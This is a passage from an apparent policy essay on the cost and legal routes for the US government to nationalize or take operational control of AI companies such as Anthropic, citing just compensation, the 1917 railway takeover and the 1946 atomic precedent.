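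The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, which normally means the market price. Daalder mentions estimates that Anthropic's share sale might raise a trillion dollars or more, but a share sale usually covers only a small part of a company, so the figure makes more sense as an estimate of the whole company's value. A trillion dollars is two-thirds of the record $1.5 trillion that the administration wanted for the Defense Department in 2026. For comparison, the government settled the claim over Enrico Fermi's patent for about $300,000.

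If Congress bought Anthropic and left out the other AI companies, the government would own one competitor while regulating the rest. Buying them all would mean separating Google's AI from its search engine and Meta's from its social networks. The government would then have to merge laboratories that use different methods, or run them as rivals with public money.

Congress could avoid much of the cost by banning or licensing AI development instead of taking the companies' property, because courts are less willing to order compensation when the government only restricts a business. But such regulation would leave the companies in private hands. The cost of outright ownership is probably the largest obstacle in ordinary times. A disaster would make Congress more willing to pay it and might also lower the companies' market price, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear utilities.

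In an emergency the government would more likely take control of the AI companies' operations and leave ownership with the shareholders, as it did with the railways in 1917. This would be faster than buying the companies, and the government would not need to take over the engineers' contracts or settle a final price. It would need a statute, however, because Congress has not restored the requisition power it let lapse in 1953. The statute would bind only people and companies within American reach. In 1946 no other country had a bomb, and Congress could reasonably hope to keep a monopoly for some years, whereas capable Chinese AI models are already available for anyone to download.
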